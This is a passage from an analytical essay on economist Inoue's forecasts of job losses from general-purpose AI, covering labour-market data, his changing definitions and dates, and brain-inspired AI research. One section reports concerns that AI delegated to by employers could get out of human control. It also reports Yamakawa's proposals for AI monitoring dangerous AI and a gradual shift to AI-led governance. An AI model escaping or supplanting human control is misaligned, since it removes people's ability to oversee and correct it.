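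Lower costs can also create demand. In his 2026 slides, Inoue makes job losses depend on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. If productivity rises by a factor a, the firm passes the whole saving on to its customers and the elasticity is a constant ε, employment is multiplied by a^(ε−1). When productivity doubles and ε is 1.5, employment rises by 41%. When ε is 0.5, as it might be for a necessity, employment falls by 29%. Inoue used this to reject the comforting distinction between AI that replaces workers and AI that makes them more productive, because either kind lets a firm make the same output with fewer people. He is right about that, but whether people lose their jobs then depends on ε, which differs from product to product. Higher demand also creates no jobs if machines can do all the work.

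Many economists expect new work to appear. Iwamoto wrote in an undated article, *人工知能（AI）等と「雇用の未来」「人材育成・働き方」*, that hardly anyone still took the 47% figure seriously, that specialists agreed on an OECD estimate that machines would replace about a tenth of jobs, and that new industries could create others. Inoue forecasts almost the opposite, with about a tenth of the population still working. But the OECD estimate was made for existing technology, so it cannot rule out what he expects of general-purpose AI.

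A newer estimate for the US is less reassuring about how easily workers can change jobs. In the McKinsey report *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) say they think the economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. But about 11 million workers may have to change occupation, and only about one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining. Roughly 85% of the growing jobs require a credential or certificate. Many people may therefore be unable to move into new jobs well before AI can do those jobs.

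Ageing would offset some of this unemployment in Japan. The World Economic Forum's *AI will transform work. Demographics will define the labour market* (2026) argues that ageing makes mass unemployment unlikely in advanced economies. Hoshino (2026), in *AIは誰の仕事を奪うのか*, estimates that in 2050 Japan would be short of about 15.7 million workers compared with 2025 if AI does not spread. If AI software spreads, some occupations would have 8.2 million workers too many, mainly in offices, while others, such as care and construction, would be 5.5 million short. If robots spread as well, there would be an overall surplus of about 13.4 million workers. In Hoshino's estimate, ageing offsets much of the job loss from automation, but not all of it. Inoue's forecast is still far more extreme, since there would be only 10 million jobs and around 40 million people of working age would be without one.

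### The labour market in 2026

Japan shows no sign of mass unemployment. In October 2026 the jobless rate was 2.4%, and there were 119 openings for every 100 jobseekers, according to Xinhua's *Japan's jobless rate unchanged at 2.4 pct in Oct* (2026). Openings rose most in information and communications, by 15.5%, and fell most in lifestyle and entertainment services, by 9.3%. Someone who expected AI to displace office work first and spare hospitality would have predicted roughly the opposite, although one month's figures are weak evidence about either kind of work.

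US employers added 165,000 jobs in October and unemployment was 4.1%, according to 日本時事新聞's *米雇用者、10月は16万5000人増 失業率4.1％、直近1年の月平均の3倍超* (2026). The average gain over the previous 12 months was 48,000 a month. A November report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US finds a clearer change in white-collar work. According to Irwin and Brown's description of the report, the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the 2005 to 2019 trend implies. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

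The researchers found that employers had never hired these workers, rather than laying them off. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June, while it barely changed in the economy as a whole. Palmer (2026) reports in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* that some recent graduates, especially in computer science, face a job market as tough as in a major recession. An unemployment rate can miss much of this, because a graduate who takes a job in a café or goes back to university does not count as unemployed.

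The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. Even if AI caused all of it, weak office hiring alongside growth elsewhere fits the uneven job market that Inoue predicted for the years before 2030. Economists who expect workers to move into other jobs would predict much the same, so the figures don't show which view is right. A 2.4% unemployment rate also doesn't refute a forecast for 2045.

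Inoue's claim about general-purpose AI would gain support if openings disappeared in the jobs that displaced workers were moving into, even as demand for what those jobs produce kept growing. Economists would have to track individual workers between occupations to see this, because national totals do not record those moves.

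## What Inoue changed after large language models

Inoue originally expected general-purpose AI to come from brain research, around 2030. Inoue (2024), in *「指示される仕事」AIで代替*, an interview for the magazine *Works*, said that ChatGPT and similar large language models had probably brought that forward to between 2025 and 2030. He described ChatGPT as general-purpose AI in its infancy. He also said he was shocked when a generative AI wrote about the history of AI much better than he could. The interview appeared a few months after his book *AI失業* (*AI Unemployment*), which Japan's Cabinet Office dates to November 2023.

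In his 2025 essay on direction work and his 2026 slides, Inoue wrote that general-purpose AI lies further along the path from generative AI to AI agents. He does not mention whole brain architecture in either of them or in the 2024 interview. One can infer from these texts that he stopped considering it the most likely route to general-purpose AI, but he does not say so in any of them.

### From generative AI to agents

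Inoue noted in 2025 that a single language model could already write, translate, program, reason about mathematics, recognise images and hold a spoken conversation. An AI agent can also operate a computer by itself to reach a goal. His examples were booking a French restaurant in Shibuya, buying train tickets from Tokyo to Kyoto, and editing a video to three minutes, adding music and uploading it. Manus, an agent from a Chinese start-up, could write a web application and put it online.

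In a hiring example Inoue gave in 2026, agents write the job advertisement, file the applications, score the CVs, arrange and summarise the interviews, and draft the contract. A person tells the agents what to do, checks the whole process and makes the final decision. Inoue also lists face-to-face contact as a human role, but marks it as optional.

In this account, agents become general-purpose AI gradually rather than through a single breakthrough, as the number of tasks that AI does well enough grows to cover most computer work. Arakawa, Yamakawa and Ichise would not have accepted such a list of abilities as a definition of general-purpose AI, but an employer deciding whether to replace a bookkeeper may not care how the AI was designed.

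### Definitions and dates

Inoue cares more about how many things an AI can do than about how clever it is at its best. He would call an AI general-purpose if it were good enough to use in place of a person, though some researchers would reserve the term for one that can make Nobel-worthy discoveries.

| Source | General-purpose AI means | Expected | General-purpose robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 slides | AI that applies its intelligence in varied situations, as people do | 2030 | No separate date |
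| 2024 interview | AI that can do about half the tasks in people's jobs, a definition he attributed to OpenAI | 2025–2030 | No separate date |
| 2025 essay | AI that does most computer tasks at or above the level of the average specialist in each | Possibly 2027 | 2030s |
| 2026 slides | AI that does most of what an average worker can do on a PC | Around 2030 | 2030s |

The 2025 standard is stricter than the 2026 one, because an average tax accountant can do things on a computer that an average worker cannot. Inoue paired the easier standard with the later date and did not explain why. He may not have changed his mind as much as this suggests. He put question marks after both dates, and elsewhere in the 2025 essay he gave a rough schedule in which general-purpose AI arrives by 2030.

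Inoue took the 2027 date from others, as he had taken 2030 from WBAI. He wrote that forecasts were converging on 2027, citing a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others. Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo had both worked at OpenAI, so their forecasts may share assumptions. The other forecasts Inoue listed hardly converge on that year. Kurzweil said 2029, and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a 2024 Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, gave a range of 5 to 20 years, or roughly 2029 to 2044.

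Inoue's forecast was less steady than his return to 2030 can suggest. WBAI's expectations supported the original date, but the forecast he made in 2026 depends on progress in language models and agents.

The new definitions also fit his growth model poorly. Output follows Y = AK only if machines do all the work, and an AI confined to computers would still leave building, caring and driving to people. AK growth could not begin until robots did those jobs too. Yet in 2026 Inoue still showed growth taking off in 2030, though he changed the label for that point from the fourth industrial revolution, as on his 2018 chart, to the emergence of general-purpose AI.

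Inoue (2025), in *How will artificial general intelligence change the economy*, suggests that AI could also partly fill this gap by automating scientific research, which would speed up technological progress. In the standard production function with a fixed number of workers, capital and output eventually grow at the same rate, n. Then n = g + αn, where g is the rate of technological progress and α is the exponent on capital, which simplifies to n = g/(1−α). If α is one third, raising g from 1% to 4% raises growth from 1.5% to 6%, even if people still do all the physical work. Growth would keep accelerating only if g kept rising.

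### Why office work goes first

Inoue expects general-purpose AI to replace office workers years before robots replace manual workers. People all over the world can use cheap software as soon as it exists, but robots also need dexterity. In the 2025 essay, he wrote that robots still struggled to grip a ripe tomato or to unfold and refold a shirt.

In the 2026 slides, Inoue explains why a robot hairdresser would be especially difficult. Heads differ in shape, the robot has to cut to the millimetre, and nobody can define a good haircut exactly. The robot might also injure the customer, and it cannot undo a cut, whereas software that drafts a bad letter can usually try again.

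Inoue thinks the cost of buying and running robots will delay their adoption more than their limited dexterity will, but his own figures cast some doubt on this. He gives a price of $20,000 to $30,000, or about 3 to 4.5 million yen, for Tesla's humanoid robot Optimus. At the higher price, a robot that lasted five years would cost 900,000 yen a year before running costs, much less than a full-time worker. A small firm might still struggle to pay up front. But if Tesla can sell a capable robot at that price, dexterity, safety and the time needed to build millions of machines are more likely obstacles.

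Inoue also wrote in 2025 that advances in AI and sensors had greatly improved robots' dexterity. If better AI keeps making robots more capable, the gap between the two dates may be short, leaving displaced office workers less time in manual jobs.

Inoue would welcome a move into such jobs and wants the government to raise their pay and status. He wrote in 2025 that many of his students enjoyed restaurant work more than desk work but felt they had to take office jobs.

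### Preferences nobody has yet expressed

Inoue defines general-purpose AI as able to do "most" computer tasks because he thinks some will remain beyond it. He bases this on his old argument about the barrier of life, which he now applies to current AI. Its neural networks resemble the nervous system in their small parts but do not copy a whole brain. According to slides from the finance ministry's 2025 seminar, Hinton disagrees and believes that AI should be able to reproduce any human trait.

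Inoue's newer version of the argument is more precise because it concerns what an AI can learn from data. He separates preferences that people have already expressed from latent ones. In his main example, an AI has studied every painting made before Impressionism, and someone then paints the first Impressionist picture. Inoue doubts that the AI could recognise the picture's appeal, because nothing in the data shows that people like such pictures. A person can look at it and notice their own reaction.

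His other example is the back-scratcher. Someone has an itch they cannot reach, finds this unpleasant and decides to make a tool. They try a prototype, find that they still itch and improve the design. An AI has no itch, so it would learn about the problem only if people told it or wrote about it online. It would also need a person to confirm that the tool worked.

An AI could still run experiments to discover preferences that nobody had expressed. It could watch people rub their backs against door frames, design 20 tools and ask 100 volunteers to try them. It could generate a thousand styles of painting and show them to people. People would still provide the reactions, but as testers rather than inventors, and a few hundred testers can guide the design of a product that millions buy.

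People with human brains can also fail to recognise what others will come to like. Critics ridiculed the Impressionists' first exhibition in Paris in 1874. This example also supports Inoue, because an AI might have abandoned the style after a quick survey of visitors. Experiments measure present reactions well, but an artist may have reason to persist with work that people will take years to appreciate.

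AI's mathematical achievements in 2026 are only indirect evidence on this question. They weaken Inoue's case for counting research among the jobs that resist automation. But someone proving a stated theorem already has a fixed goal, and software can check every step of a formal proof, while nobody has a comparable way to check whether people will come to love a new style of painting.

### Direction work

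Inoue expects two kinds of office work to survive because AI cannot access latent preferences. Direction work means deciding what AI should make and instructing it. Ghost work is the hidden human labour that keeps AI running, such as labelling violent images to train software to recognise them.

Inoue predicted in 2025 that direction work would increase explosively because anyone with an idea could turn it into a product. A phone app that took a skilled engineer three months might take someone with no programming experience under three days. An ambitious animated film that took a director and 50 illustrators a year might take a director alone just over a month.

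These examples suggest many more products, but not necessarily more jobs. The old film needs 612 person-months of work and the new one slightly more than one. Filmmaking would employ as many people as before only if audiences wanted about 500 times as many films. In the same issue of *Works*, the novelist Keiichiro Hirano pointed out that people have only so many hours a day to read or watch anything.

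Inoue has been inconsistent about how many people could earn a living this way. In 2024 he said that only some people had the flair for direction work, and that most would do ghost work or physical jobs. In 2025 he expected most office workers to move into direction work, including developing products and businesses. In 2026 he again asked whether more than a handful could live on it. He now expects that by 2050 only a small minority will work in CMH jobs, while most people build their lives around hobbies, housework, raising children and play.

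Some creative work may survive because customers care who does it, a reason unrelated to copying brains. Hirano thought readers wanted an emotional connection with a person living in the same times. According to the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter's *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report* (2025), the AI researcher Hitoshi Matsubara pointed to a similar case in shogi, where AI plays better than any professional, yet the champion Sota Fujii has brought the human game unprecedented attention. Customers probably don't care in the same way who does their bookkeeping.

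### The risk of losing control

In the 2026 slides, Inoue gives another reason for keeping people at work. Many people think that a highly advanced AI might get out of control and destroy humanity, and also that it will take every job. He calls these beliefs contradictory, because people must make the important decisions as long as AI might get out of control.

They contradict each other only if people act on the danger. Employers might hand decisions to AI to save money, and it might then get out of control. People would have lost both their jobs and control of AI.

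Even careful employers might need few people to oversee AI agents. Suppose a hiring department of 20 people keeps only the instructions, checks and final decisions, which make up a tenth of the work, and gives the rest to agents. Two people could then do the work that the department keeps. More checking would require more staff, but firms might also use AI for much of the checking.

### What the brain researchers did next

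Yamakawa, who chairs the organisation from which Inoue took his original date, has come to doubt that people can keep advanced AI under control. In *超知能と人類の架け橋としてのヒト脳型AI*, Yamakawa (2024) proposed AI modelled on the human brain as a bridge between people and superintelligence (AI more intelligent than humans). Researchers could match its computations to brain activity to help interpret states such as pain and empathy. Such an AI would think like a person but at nearly the speed of a superintelligence, so it could explain each side to the other and argue for humanity's survival.

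Yamakawa wanted to publish a design early so that developers could convert the first general-purpose AI into a brain-like one, whoever built it. Under this plan, whole brain architecture no longer has to produce the first general-purpose AI. But that AI may work quite differently from a brain, and Yamakawa did not explain how developers would convert it.

On 13 June 2025 he published a manifesto calling for people and AI to live together and protect each other's well-being. Yamakawa (2026), in *Greetings on the Establishment of "Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter"*, announced a group to pursue this within the AI Alignment Network. At a July 2025 event about the manifesto, he had made four proposals:

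- methods that lead AI to develop ethics favourable to people
- AI systems that monitor and restrain dangerous ones
- an international treaty for joint defence by people and AI
- human organisations that AI trusts to help lead a gradual move from human-led to AI-led governance

Inoue expects people to keep a role because AI is dangerous, but the second and fourth proposals would reduce that role. When someone asked what people could offer AI, Yamakawa pointed to the robustness and redundancy of biological societies. Participants also discussed the objection that AI might surpass people too quickly to form a partnership with them.

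Ichisugi has continued the engineering work. In the design by Ichisugi and colleagues, an agent selects one of its learned rules about five times a second, based on its current subgoal and the contents of a small memory. The rule makes it act on the world or change its own memory, and a chain of memory changes amounts to reasoning. The agent can reuse a routine from one task in another. The team has paused scaling up its neocortex model so that it can build a small demonstration that would convince people at a glance that brain-like general-purpose AI is possible.

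They think this approach could, with more researchers, reach a human-like intelligence that extensions of current language models cannot. Even if they are right, that would not necessarily affect Inoue's forecast, because an AI could do most PC work without thinking like a person.

### Inoue's dates in late 2026

Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which goes well beyond the bookings and video edits Inoue described in 2025. Programming is easier to check than most office work, so success at it does not show that AI can do most of what an average worker does on a PC. Inoue has not specified which tasks count or how reliably an AI must do them, so two people could accept his definition and still disagree about whether general-purpose AI had already arrived.

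In Inoue's summary of the *AI 2027* timetable, AI takes over simple programming in 2026 and the job market for young people falls into turmoil. In 2027, AI does almost all programming and speeds up AI research, and general-purpose AI arrives.

If that scenario is right, "around 2030" is too late and Inoue's earlier suggestion of 2027 was closer. But the scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research, and success at research would not by itself show when AI can handle office work in general.

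The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI's economic effects will appear slowly, because people and organisations take a long time to change how they work. Inoue partly agrees, since he expects firms to take years to reorganise. If reorganising takes decades in many industries, general-purpose AI could arrive in 2027 and most office workers could still retire from their present occupations.
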